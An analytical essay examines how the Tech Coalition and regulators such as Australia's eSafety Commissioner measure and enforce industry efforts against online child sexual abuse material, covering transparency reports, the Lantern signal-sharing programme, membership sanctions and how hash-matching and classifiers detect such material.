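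The video project is the best evidence that the coalition itself has made a difference. Google and Meta each scanned for abuse videos without the coalition, but neither could translate the other's video fingerprints alone. Once the translation existed, both found abuse material they had been missing. The figures come from the coalition, and the companies might have reached an agreement without it. But they had failed to do so for years, and the work began only after the coalition had money and staff.

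## What transparency reports show and leave out

When the Tech Coalition relaunched in June 2020, its 18 members, which were also fighting attempts to limit encryption, promised to "improve and standardise" their yearly disclosures about child exploitation, according to Reuters' *Battling anti encryption drive tech companies pledge new child abuse disclosures* (2020). Standardising was the harder part, because outsiders can only compare companies that count the same things in the same way.

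### The Trust framework

The coalition took two years to produce a common format. On 2 June 2022 it launched a voluntary guide to reporting, which it revised in July 2024. Under the Tech Coalition's *Trust*, a company should report at least once a year on its policies, the systems that enforce them, and the results in numbers. The coalition asks every company for three numbers, whatever its business:

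- how much abusive content or conduct it identified and acted on;
- how many user accounts it identified and acted on;
- how many reports it sent to outside authorities, such as NCMEC.

All the other numbers are optional, including those on how a company found the material, how long it took to act, and how often users appealed successfully. Each company also sets its own definitions. Trust doesn't define "child" or set a unit of counting, so one company may count files and another posts. The Tech Coalition acknowledges in the document that two companies can both follow the framework and still publish figures that can't be compared.

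There are decent reasons for this looseness in reporting. The coalition's members include domain registries and payment firms, and a count of removed images would mean little for them. Small companies need time to build systems that produce these figures, and too much detail about detection could help offenders avoid it.

In 2025, 42 of the 57 members that answered the Tech Coalition's survey (74%) were aligned with Trust, 25 of them fully and 17 partly. A year earlier, the figure was 24 of 45 (53%). The coalition had predicted a rise because the European Union's Digital Services Act required companies to publish transparency reports by April 2025. Many members published their first ones that spring, so some of the growth in voluntary reporting was legal compliance.

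The coalition does not name the members in each group. Its annual report for 2025 links to documents from 35 members, seven fewer than the 42 it counts as at least partly aligned. At least five of the links, for Bumble, GoDaddy, Grindr, Niantic and Spotify, lead to disclosures under the EU law. Members have kept the promise to improve their disclosures, at least in that more of them now publish something, but they have standardised only three numbers, and those only loosely.

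The Tech Coalition has since extended the framework to companies that build AI models. Its *Transparency reporting for generative AI* includes help with interpreting red-teaming results and is meant to make reports more consistent "while preserving flexibility".

### What 317 mileposts amount to

In April 2026 the coalition published *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). It bases this claim on mileposts, the voluntary improvements that members report having made. Members reported 317 mileposts in 2025, up from 122 in 2024. Of the 317, 98 were in prevention, 117 in detection and 102 in the response to abuse.

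For 2024 the Tech Coalition listed seven categories of milepost, including publishing a transparency report and "wellness", which covers support for staff who have to look at abuse material. The published totals are unweighted counts, so a new counselling scheme and a new system for scanning every uploaded video could each add one. As with the hashing figures, the coalition does not reveal which company reached which milepost.

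The coalition's growth explains some of the increase, though probably not most of it. The 2024 total came from 45 companies and the 2025 total from 57, so the average per company rose from 2.7 mileposts to 5.6. At the 2024 average, 57 companies would have reported about 155 mileposts, so by this estimate the 12 extra companies account for about 33 of the 195 additional mileposts.

But newcomers may also have raised the average, because a company that has just joined often has the most left to do. Wizz, which had to improve its protections to qualify, may be one example. If the older members had only repeated their 122 mileposts, the newcomers would have needed 13 to 16 each to make up the rest. That seems like a lot, but the coalition's reports do not list individual mileposts, so it is hard to know how many a company could reach in a year.

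Other answers from the same surveys offer a partial check.

| Measure | 2024 (45 companies) | 2025 (57 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Users can report abuse inside the product | 36 (80%) | 46 (81%) |
| Warnings shown to potential offenders | 14 (31%) | 17 (30%) |
| Warnings shown to potential victims | 10 (22%) | 10 (18%) |
| Extra information sent to authorities after a first report | 24 (53%) | 39 (68%) |

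The last row shows real progress. As a share of the membership, the other three measures grew only slightly or fell in a year when prevention mileposts rose from 37 to 98. Almost all of the increase from 36 to 46 came from having more members, though the Tech Coalition presented it as a sign that reporting tools were spreading. These figures are consistent with the milepost count, because a company can earn a milepost by improving something it already has. But they suggest that "more than doubles" does not mean that protection doubled.

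The coalition also overstated how many companies were involved. The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, a web summary, credits "60 companies" with the 317 mileposts. Only 57 companies answered the survey, and three of those had advanced none.

The Tech Coalition defends mileposts by arguing that the best safeguards stop abuse before it happens, which makes their effect very hard to measure. It therefore counts the steps that companies take. This is fair, since a company that adds parental controls cannot count the crimes they prevented. But the coalition could still publish the list of mileposts and how many members reached each one, without naming any of them.

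### Lantern's numbers

The figures from Lantern, the coalition's programme for sharing signals about suspected abuse, come closer to measuring results. Lantern launched in 2023 to deal with offenders who use several services, for instance by meeting a child in a game and then moving to a messaging app. When a company finds such a case, it acts on its own service and uploads a signal, such as a username, a web address or the hash of a file. Other companies check the signal against their own services and decide for themselves whether to act.

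The Tech Coalition has published two versions of Lantern's results for 2025. The annual report gives 27,646 web addresses (URLs) and 17,778 pieces of content that companies acted on, while the web summary swaps the two numbers. The *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives a total of 26,119 pieces of content for 2023 to 2025 combined, so the web summary's figure of 27,646 for 2025 alone must be wrong.

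The mistake is minor, but comparing the right numbers with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* turns up something more interesting.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Companies reporting results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| URLs acted on | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 |

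Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, and more of them reported results, but they acted on 69% fewer accounts and 80% fewer URLs. The coalition's press release does not mention these declines. It leads with the total of more than 350,000 actions since the launch, about 69% of which date from 2024.

The fall does not prove that Lantern is getting worse. Companies report their results voluntarily, and the Tech Coalition describes the totals as a minimum and warns that they change as companies adjust how they track results. The mix of signals also changed. Companies shared 52,761 pieces of account information in 2024 and 6,941 in 2025, which could by itself lead to fewer closed accounts. Some signals also concern activity that the receiving company has already dealt with, so the coalition wants more recent ones.

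A single large company may have caused most of the drop in actions on URLs by changing how it counted blocked links. In 2024, 123,044 of the 135,077 actions on URLs were blocks that stopped users from sharing a link, and the other 12,033 were removals by the company hosting the page. The coalition does not attribute results to individual companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a counting change explains the drop.

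A success rate would be more informative than these totals. In a small trial in 2024, one company sent another the usernames of confirmed offenders, and the second acted on 73.5% of them. Dividing Lantern's total actions by its total signals would not give a comparable rate, because one signal can lead to many actions, or to none until years later.

Individual cases are better evidence that Lantern works. In one, a man in Britain appeared to be coercing several boys into making abuse material. He seemed to be a head coach at a children's football academy. Twitch had already reported the activity to NCMEC, but its signals through Lantern helped Meta find the man's account on its own service. The police later confirmed his arrest. Such cases cannot show how often Lantern succeeds, because the coalition chooses which ones to publish.

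Lantern's figures on types of abuse also need careful reading. Signals related to AI-generated material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. All 5,641 were URLs from social media companies, most commonly links to "nudify" services, which produce fake nude images of real people. The rise partly reflects what a few companies chose to share, and the Tech Coalition warns against treating such figures as measures of prevalence. The coalition also names the eight companies that had enrolled in Lantern but were not yet contributing regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom.

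### Why more reports can be good news

CyberTipline report counts are the most widely quoted numbers in this field and among the easiest to misread. Suppose that users upload 100,000 abusive files to a service in a year, and the company finds 10% of them and sends 10,000 reports. The next year users upload the same number, but the company installs a better scanner, finds 30% and sends 30,000 reports. With the old scanner, it would also have sent 30,000 reports if its existing users had uploaded three times as many abusive files, or if its number of users had tripled and the new ones had behaved like the old ones.

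A fall in the number of reports is just as ambiguous. It could mean that offenders have left the platform, or that the company has encrypted its users' messages and can no longer read them. Judging companies by how few reports they make would reward those that do not look for abuse.

Three further figures would help distinguish between these explanations. The first is prevalence, the amount of abuse material relative to everything on the service. A company can estimate it by checking a random sample of uploads or views, but the sample would have to be enormous because abuse material is rare, and no company can sample messages it cannot read. Only companies can make this estimate, because outsiders cannot legally collect the material.

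The next measure is the share of abusive files that a company misses. Running the company's scanner over abusive files that users reported can give a rough idea of this share and show where the scanner is weak, but users never see most of what offenders send each other in private. The last measure is response time, the delay between a user's report and the company's action. A count of removals doesn't reflect this delay, because a video adds one to the count whether the company removes it after ten minutes or ten days.

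Trust makes reporting response time optional and asks companies only to "consider options" for estimating prevalence. It does not list the share of abuse material that companies miss. The coalition does suggest that companies break down their findings by how the material was discovered. This gives some indication of what scanning misses, because users often report material that scanning did not catch. The coalition planned to finish its guidance on measuring prevalence in 2026.

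Even a perfect count of reports would not show what they achieved. Many reports without a usable address or date may protect fewer children than a small number of good ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote a Stanford study of the CyberTipline, called on companies to fill in the important fields accurately and consistently. In *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Pfefferkorn also asked the police to work with researchers to establish how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecutions.

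### What Australia made companies answer

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can compel companies to disclose information by sending them legal notices backed by civil penalties, and it can publish summaries of their answers. It sent its first notices in August 2022, to companies including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, and published the results that December.

Apple and Microsoft told the regulator that they did not scan files stored in iCloud and OneDrive for known abuse material. Neither used any technology to detect live abuse in video calls on FaceTime, Skype or Teams. Microsoft took two days on average to respond to user reports, while Snap took four minutes. Meta said that a user banned from Facebook for child abuse was not always banned from Instagram, which it also owns.

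The coalition's surveys count companies, but the regulator asked about each service separately, which made it much harder for a good answer about one product to hide a bad answer about another.

A second round, published in October 2023, covered Google, TikTok, Twitch, Discord and X, formerly Twitter. Discord said it did not monitor livestreams for abuse because doing so would be "prohibitively expensive". The share of abuse material that X detected proactively fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company, though X said the rate had since improved. This rate is a rough substitute for the missing figure on how much abuse material scanning fails to catch. The number of removals could have risen even as the rate fell.

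In July 2024 the regulator required Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. Repeating the questions shows whether anything has changed, and the first of these reports, in August 2025, showed that little had. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* that many of the gaps from 2022 and 2023 remained "without any meaningful or tangible action being taken".

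That report also criticised Apple and YouTube for not tracking how many user reports of abuse they received and not disclosing how long they took to respond, according to New Kerala. Without counting user reports, the companies could not have published the total in a voluntary report.

In its second report, in February 2026, eSafety recognised some progress but found that platforms were still doing too little to detect live abuse in video calls and newly created abuse material. The third, in July 2026, focused on sexual extortion, in which offenders obtain intimate images and then demand money or more images. More than 2,000 Australians had complained about it to the regulator in six months. According to Xinhua's *Social media giants failing to address rising rates of sexual extortion* (2026), some platforms gave users no clear and accessible way to report it, and some made too little use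 of software that recognises the scripts offenders follow.

The companies dispute some of this. Google replied to the August 2025 report that the criticism was about "reporting metrics, not online safety performance", and that YouTube's systems removed more than 99% of abuse content before anyone flagged or viewed it. Google has a point that a company can be good at removing abuse and bad at reporting metrics. But the 99% can only refer to the abuse that YouTube found, so YouTube could report the same figure even if it missed half of the abusive videos on the site.

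Apple raised a more fundamental objection in 2023, arguing that scanning everyone's private iCloud files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to wider surveillance. People can reasonably disagree about whether those risks outweigh the benefit to children, and they can have that debate because the notices put Apple's choice on the record.

Compelled answers also have limits. The regulator decides what to emphasise in its summaries, and it has an interest in showing that regulation is needed. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work. She called for regulators to have the power and technical skill to examine platforms and AI systems themselves. If many of the gaps from 2022 remained in 2025, forcing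 companies to admit a weakness was often not enough to make them fix it.

Voluntary reporting also has some advantages over a regulator's notices. The periodic notices went to eight providers, while the coalition has 60 members in many countries, including small companies that no regulator is likely to question soon. Companies may also tell each other about failures that they would hide from a regulator that could punish them. Sean Litton, the coalition's chief executive, stresses in *Child safety is a defining test for the tech industry* that offenders exploit the gaps between platforms. A notice to a single company does little to close those gaps.

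None of this is a reason for the voluntary reports to be so vague. The Australian regulator's questions are public, and coalition members that have received its notices have already had to prepare answers. The coalition could add the most useful questions to Trust, starting with which services a company scans and how long it takes to respond.

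## What happens to a member that falls short

The Tech Coalition decides who may join, so it could make better reporting a condition of membership. Its *Membership criteria* set nine conditions for "all applicants and current members". Three are fairly easy to check. A member must be a technology-related company with a product that child sexual exploitation could affect, must ban abuse material in its published rules, and must be able to receive reports of illegal material and act on them "as appropriate". The other six are mostly about attitudes and intentions, such as a "desire" to combat abuse, support for transparency, and a commitment to working with civil society groups.

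None of the nine conditions requires a member to use hash-matching, publish a transparency report or answer the coalition's annual survey, and none covers suspension or expulsion. The coalition's bylaws may well allow the board to remove a member, as trade association bylaws usually do, but there is no public record of the board doing so.

### Companies that review one another

According to the Tech Coalition, the board that reviews members' mileposts had eleven directors in August 2026, all from member companies. Apple and Discord had gained seats since the 2025 report, and Yubo had lost one. Under membership tiers the Tech Coalition published earlier, the companies that paid the most automatically got a permanent seat, while those in the cheapest tier could not sit on the board.

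The six companies that had to answer the Australian regulator's periodic notices each have a seat on the board. Their representatives know the subject well, but they have a reason not to set a standard that their own employers would fail.

The Tech Coalition has not named the three members that skipped its 2025 survey or the three that answered but had advanced no milepost, and it announced no sanction against any of them. It reported that one member out of 45 had advanced none in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same company reported no progress again in 2025.

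There may be innocent explanations. The 2024 survey left out two members that had not yet finished joining, and something similar may have happened in 2025. A company with strong protections may also have little left to add in a given year.

The only documented removal is from the signal-sharing programme Lantern, which has stricter rules than the coalition. Participants sign a legal agreement with one another. Every year they must also train their staff, answer a survey on their legal obligations and have their handling of the data assessed. In 2024, 25 of the 26 participants completed this process. The other did not, despite help from the coalition, and had to leave. The Tech Coalition did not name it, and it may not have been a coalition member, since Lantern is also open to other companies.

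That company lost its place for failing a compliance process, not for failing to find abuse. Contributing signals to Lantern is voluntary, and the coalition stresses that its list of active participants is not meant to penalise companies that aren't on it. Still, the case shows that the coalition can enforce a definite rule when a breach could cause legal trouble for the other members.

### X's standing since 2022

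X, then called Twitter, was a member of the coalition when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. That December, it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside volunteers who advised it on online harms (Fortune, 2022). Twitter's membership lapsed in March 2023. According to The Daily Beast's *Twitter Moves to Rejoin Group Fighting Online Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, the new chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, approved the $40,000 annual fee to rejoin, partly to reassure advertisers.

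Twitter's revenue was $5.08 billion in 2021, so it could easily afford the fee. Musk merged Twitter into a new company, X Corp., the same month the membership lapsed. The lapse may have been an oversight, and there is no sign that the coalition forced it.

X seems to have been back in the coalition by January 2024, when Yaccarino called the coalition an "instrumental" partner in *Written Testimony of Linda Yaccarino* (2024). She told senators that X had sent NCMEC 850,000 reports in 2023, more than eight times as many as Twitter had sent in 2022. She said that since July 2023 X had been checking every video and GIF for abuse material "for the first time ever". By this account, Twitter had not checked all videos and GIFs during its earlier membership.

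Her written answers a week later, in *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), were less flattering to X. The company had about 2,300 people working on trust and safety, down from 3,317 in May 2022. It had published no transparency report covering the United States since April 2023, though it aimed to resume regular global reports in 2024. It published one that September.

X had become worse on some measures and better on others, so a fair board might have kept it as a member. It is not known whether the board discussed X's membership. By the end of 2024 the coalition was listing X among the 12 companies that contributed regularly to Lantern, and its 2025 annual report links to X's transparency page alongside those of other members.

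In January 2026 X's chatbot, Grok, caused an international scandal by producing sexualised images of women and children. No headline on the Tech Coalition's *News* page from December 2025 to August 2026 mentions X, Grok or a sanction against any member. The coalition may have raised the matter in private. But its criteria gave it little to enforce, because X banned abuse material, accepted reports of it and could cite its work with groups such as Thorn.

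The Australian industry group DIGI removed X from its voluntary code on misinformation in November 2023, after the campaign group Reset Australia complained. According to Brookes, in *Musk shtick*, X had taken away the tools that let users report misinformation and had stopped cooperating with DIGI. DIGI publicly called this a "serious breach". Information Age reported that DIGI also suspended X's membership of the association in June 2025 over unpaid fees.

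DIGI could act because its code contained a specific duty and outsiders could complain about a breach. But its strongest penalty was removal, which also released X from the code's reporting commitments. A company can also release itself by leaving. According to MediaWell's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*, Twitter left the European Union's voluntary code in 2023, a few months after officials criticised it for sending an incomplete report.

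### Why the coalition might keep a weak member

The help the Tech Coalition describes giving its members suggests an argument against expulsion, though the coalition has not published one. Its *Membership services* lists mentoring by staff from other companies and an individual assessment of a member's protections. Its *Join the global tech community protecting children online* adds exclusive research and briefings on new risks. An expelled company would lose this help, and the children using its service would probably be no safer.

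Members are also more likely to admit failures to one another if the admission can't be reported in the press or used to expel them. If members could lose their place for reporting no progress, some would report trivial milestones instead.

Non-members can already obtain PhotoDNA licences through the coalition, use its free Pathways resources and apply to join Lantern, which weakens the argument about shared tools. An expelled company would mainly lose the mentoring, the working groups and the right to call itself a member. That last loss might matter a good deal to a company like X, which reportedly rejoined partly to win over advertisers. The coalition has good reason to keep working-group discussions confidential, but it could still name the members that failed to return a survey.

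The coalition may have another reason for caution, since an association of competing companies that expelled X could expect a lawsuit. MediaPost's *X Rejoins GARM To Win Back Advertisers* reported that X had also rejoined the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group that set standards for where ads appear. About a month later, in August 2024, X sued the group, accusing it of organising an illegal boycott, and the group shut down within days.

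### Pressure from outside

Journalists have sometimes got quick results. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal, working with academic researchers, reported that Instagram's search and recommendation systems were helping people find accounts that sold abuse material. Instagram's owner, Meta, was a prominent member of the coalition. For some searches, Instagram warned users that the results might contain child sexual abuse but let them view the results anyway. It removed that option only after the newspaper asked about it.

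Under consumer protection law, state attorneys general can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. In 2008, investigators for New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, posed as customers and complained to internet providers about online discussion groups that carried abuse images. The providers ignored the complaints, although their terms of service promised action. Cuomo threatened to sue for fraud and deceptive business practices, and Verizon, Time Warner Cable and Sprint agreed to block the groups. His office had identified 88 such groups, but Time Warner Cable dropped all discussion groups, so its customers also lost thousands of lawful ones.

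Oregon and Virginia made a similar argument in November 2026 when they sued SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the states accuse SpaceX of misleading consumers about how safe its AI products were. SpaceX replied that the people who made the images had broken its terms and deliberately bypassed its safeguards. If the states win, companies will have to be more careful about advertising safety measures they do not enforce.

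California's investigation and pressure from European regulators probably both contributed to the limits that X put on Grok in January 2026, though credit is harder to assign in this case. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported that California was already investigating, while an account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre credits the European pressure.

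Payment companies perhaps have the most direct power. In December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described how Pornhub, a pornography site that let almost anyone upload videos, hosted recordings of child abuse. Within a week Visa and Mastercard had stopped processing payments on the site. Pornhub then removed all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library. The payment companies' decision also cut the income of lawful performers, who had no say in it.

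Advertisers forced a similar change at YouTube in February 2019. A video blogger showed that paedophiles were leaving comments on innocent videos of children to direct one another to particular moments. Disney, Nestlé and other companies paused their advertising, and before the end of the month YouTube announced that it would disable comments on most videos featuring minors.

Regulators' fines have a mixed record. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalised ads on videos made for children. This was a privacy case, but it shows that a fine combined with a binding order can change a large company's conduct.

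Australia's eSafety Commissioner had less success with X, which it fined A$610,500 in October 2023 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the regulator had sent its notice to Twitter, a company that no longer existed. X lost in court in 2024 and on appeal in 2025, but defending the small fine took the regulator nearly two years.

All these outsiders could take away something the company wanted, or threaten to, and none of them needed its consent. But most acted only after a scandal, and they rarely deal with an unpublicized failure at a company that nobody is watching.

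### Did the threat of law produce the pledges?

The original coalition formed in 2006 after a critical speech by the US Attorney General, and its relaunch as Project Protect in 2020 also came at a time of political pressure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The British government proposes a legal duty of care for online platforms |
| September and November 2019 | The New York Times publishes its investigations into abuse material online |
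| December 2019 | US senators warn Apple and Facebook that Congress will act if they do not |
| 5 March 2020 | Senators introduce the EARN IT bill, and five governments publish the Voluntary Principles |
| 11 June 2020 | The coalition launches Project Protect |
| 2 July 2020 | The Senate Judiciary Committee approves an amended EARN IT bill, 22–0 |

EARN IT threatened to weaken Section 230, a 1996 law that technology companies value highly because it protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. Under the original bill, a commission would have drawn up best practices against child abuse material. A company that neither followed them nor took other reasonable measures would have lost its protection in cases involving such material. The amended bill made the best practices voluntary but would have removed the protection from all companies in these cases.

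The order of events fits the claim that companies make pledges to head off laws, but does not prove that claim. The newspaper investigations could have prompted both the bill and the relaunch. The coalition had also consulted experts before the launch, so it may have begun planning before the senators introduced their bill.

If the bill had been the main motive, the companies' commitment should have risen and fallen with its prospects. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate, but its sponsors introduced it again in 2022 and 2023, while the coalition's income fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023. Income is a crude measure of commitment, and members may have paid for the relaunch in advance. Even so, the drop is evidence against the idea that companies were responding to this one bill. More likely, the general prospect of regulation affected when they made promises and how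 much they publicized them.

In written answers to senators in February 2024, Yaccarino said that X welcomed the development of best practices but opposed making Section 230 protection depend on them. That condition would have exposed X to a new penalty for ignoring the practices.

Britain has since made some of these standards binding. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its codes call for hash-matching on many large services and on high-risk file-sharing services of any size, though a company may use another method if it meets the same legal duty. By October 2025 two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, had introduced hash-matching after Ofcom began looking into the sector.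 Several others blocked British users instead, which protects children much less because the files remain available in other countries.

The Act's separate duties to protect children from harmful content took effect in July 2025. *Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety*, by the campaign group 5Rights, describes the early results. After Ofcom intervened, Meta, Roblox and Snap agreed to tell it when they updated their risk assessments, and Snap also agreed to introduce effective age checks. TikTok and YouTube made no significant commitments and said their feeds were already safe for children. Seven in ten children aged 11 to 17 were still coming across harmful content, the same share as before the duties took effect. That figure covers many kinds of content besides sexual abuse, and 5Rights wants stricter rules, but it is a reason not to assume that a law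 works as soon as it applies.

Under Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021, industry associations, including DIGI, drafted codes for their own sectors. The eSafety Commissioner could then register a code, which made it binding, or reject it and write a standard instead. Companies proposed their own rules, as they do in a voluntary pledge, but the commissioner judged whether those rules were good enough.

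In 2023 the commissioner registered six of the eight codes and rejected two, one for messaging and e-mail and the other for websites, apps and online storage. The commissioner objected that neither draft had a strong enough commitment to detect known abuse material. Companies had been promising to find such material since 2006, yet the industry's drafts still fell short when the promise was about to become enforceable.

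The commissioner's own standards took effect in December 2024. They require many of these services to detect known material where technically feasible, without forcing companies to weaken encryption. For new material, companies need only take appropriate steps to disrupt and deter it.

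## Finding abuse material that no list contains

Australia's standards require much more of companies for known material than for new material, largely because finding each takes different tools. According to the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), hash-matching is cheap and makes few mistakes, but it cannot find new material. Classifiers can find it, but they make more mistakes and people must check their results.

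### How hash-matching works

A harmless picture, such as a photograph of a white lighthouse at dusk, can show how the method works. A simple matching program removes the colour and shrinks the picture to a four-by-four grid of squares. It records each square's average brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It then averages all 16 numbers and replaces each one with a single bit, which is 1 if the square is brighter than the average and 0 if it is darker. Those 16 bits are the picture's fingerprint, or hash.

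The table compares the original photograph with a copy saved again at lower quality, and with a new photograph of the same lighthouse taken from further along the beach. The numbers are illustrative.

| Row of squares | Original | Resaved copy | New photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40, 42, 200, 45 → 0010 | 41, 43, 198, 44 → 0010 | 205, 44, 41, 43 → 1000 |
| Second | 50, 48, 210, 52 → 0010 | 49, 49, 209, 53 → 0010 | 208, 50, 47, 49 → 1000 |
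| Third | 60, 58, 205, 61 → 0010 | 61, 57, 206, 60 → 0010 | 201, 62, 60, 59 → 1000 |
| Bottom | 104, 118, 190, 122 → 1111 | 99, 119, 189, 123 → 0111 | 188, 70, 72, 75 → 1000 |
| Average brightness | 100.3 | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Bits that differ from the original | – | 1 | 9 |

To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits that differ between their fingerprints. Suppose it treats two pictures as the same if they differ in no more than two bits. The resaved copy then matches, because resaving changed every number slightly but pushed only one square, which was already close to the average, from 1 to 0. The new photograph differs in nine bits and does not match. Two fingerprints picked at random would differ in about eight, so by this measure the new photograph is no closer to the original than an unrelated picture would be.

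Matching cannot find new abuse material because a fingerprint records where one particular picture is light and dark, not what it shows. A new photograph could match only by accident. With 16-bit fingerprints, such accidents would be fairly common, because about one in 480 random fingerprints falls within two bits of any given one. Real tools use much longer fingerprints, which makes accidents far rarer.

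PhotoDNA works on the same principle, but it compares numbers instead of single bits. The Tech Coalition explains that each company sets its own threshold for a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures, so many companies have people check the results. For video, PhotoDNA selects individual frames and matches each one.

A fingerprint discards almost everything in the file, so nobody can convert one company's format into another's. Someone has to run the other company's program on the original video. Google and Meta therefore needed NCMEC, which holds the videos, to make their two systems compatible. The Tech Coalition was already pursuing "universal video hashing" with Thorn in 2021. It says the project processed 435,000 videos in 2025, more than half of its total since launch.

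### Why matching came first

In 2006, the coalition's founders chose to look for known images, and Facebook's study of its reports from late 2020 suggests this was a sensible place to start. More than 90% of the material resembled material reported earlier, and six videos made up over half of the total, so Facebook could have caught a large part with a very short list.

Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it* also describes a study of 150 accounts that the company had reported for uploading abuse material in 2020 and early 2021. Meta estimated that more than 75% of them had shared the material without meaning to harm a child, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. The company warned against treating the findings as precise. If they are roughly right, many of the duplicates came from viral sharing, and catching them did little to find children who were still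 being abused.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a campaign group, called the 90% figure "wildly deceptive" because of the way Meta's automated detection works. The figure shows that a great deal of known material was circulating, even if Facebook missed other material, but it cannot show that new abuse is rare.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives newer figures for the whole industry. Companies reported 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos that year, and 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. These percentages are not directly comparable with Facebook's, which also counted near-copies as duplicates. A unique file is also not necessarily new, because it can differ from all the others in the count and still have been on a list for years. Still, 13.9 million different images are far too many for a short list to cover.

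Catching old material is worth doing for the victims' sake. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC.

The lists depend on people finding new files. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that assesses and removes abuse material, added 317,101 images and videos to its own list that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A company that only matches files against these lists benefits from this work but adds very little to it. The Tech Coalition reported that only 38% of its members were contributing hashes or keywords to NCMEC's industry list in 2021.

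### What classifiers cost

Developers build a classifier by training a model on many examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. The model gives each new file a score, and the company flags files that score above a threshold it sets. Human reviewers then check the flagged files. If they confirm that a file is abusive, the company reports it, and its hash can go on the shared lists.

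The main difficulty is that abusive files are very rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose, as an illustration, that users upload a billion files and 1,000 of them are abusive. A classifier that finds 90% of the abusive files and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would find 900 abusive files but also flag about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. If checking a flag takes 30 seconds, reviewers would need about 8,300 hours to find those 900 files.

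The company can make the classifier stricter or use it on fewer files. The table gives an illustrative version of each choice.

| Illustrative choice | Files checked | Abusive files among them | Abusive files found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every upload | 1 billion | 1,000 | 900 | About 1 million | 0.09% |
| Check every upload with a stricter cut-off | 1 billion | 1,000 | 700 | About 100,000 | 0.7% |
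| Check only uploads from suspicious accounts | 1 million | 500 | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% |

The stricter cut-off removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses 200 more abusive files. Checking only suspicious accounts makes the reviewers' work manageable but misses the 500 abusive files that other accounts uploaded. Companies can also use a classifier to decide which files reviewers should look at first. Google offers its Content Safety API mainly for this purpose.

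A false alarm can do serious harm if reviewers do not catch it. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took of his young son's infection to show a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Cases like this are a good reason for companies to use classifiers carefully, but not to avoid them.

Developers also need many labelled examples, and few organisations can lawfully hold abuse material. Text is easier to obtain but still takes a lot of work. In one coalition project, a member company in the Asia-Pacific region built a Korean-language classifier to detect grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. According to the Tech Coalition, the developers needed labels for more than 4 million lines and 50,000 conversations, which they translated from English using another member's software.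 They found cultural nuances hard to capture. Early results were promising, but the company was still testing the classifier internally when the coalition described the project.

### How far classifiers have spread

The Tech Coalition's surveys show rapid growth in the use of classifiers for images and video. The table gives the figures as shares of the coalition's 31 members in 2022 and of the 57 that answered the 2025 survey. A dash means the coalition gave no comparable figure for 2022.

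| What the classifier detects | Members using it in 2022 | Members using it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 13 (42%) | 41 (72%) |
| Abusive videos | 4 (13%) | 32 (56%) |
| Text about child sexual abuse | – | 18 (32%) |
| Grooming | – | 12 (21%) |
| Sexual extortion | – | 8 (14%) |

Image and video classifiers each gained 28 users, while the number of companies rose by 26. Newcomers that already had classifiers could, in theory, account for nearly all of the growth. As with hashing, the surveys do not show how many of its services each company checks with classifiers.

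The figures for grooming are much less encouraging. In early 2021, 37% of the companies in the survey by the WeProtect Global Alliance and the coalition used tools to detect grooming, which would be about 12 of the 32 if all answered the question. Four years later, 12 coalition members had a grooming classifier. These figures give no sign of progress, though they don't prove that nothing changed, because the surveys covered different companies and asked about slightly different things.

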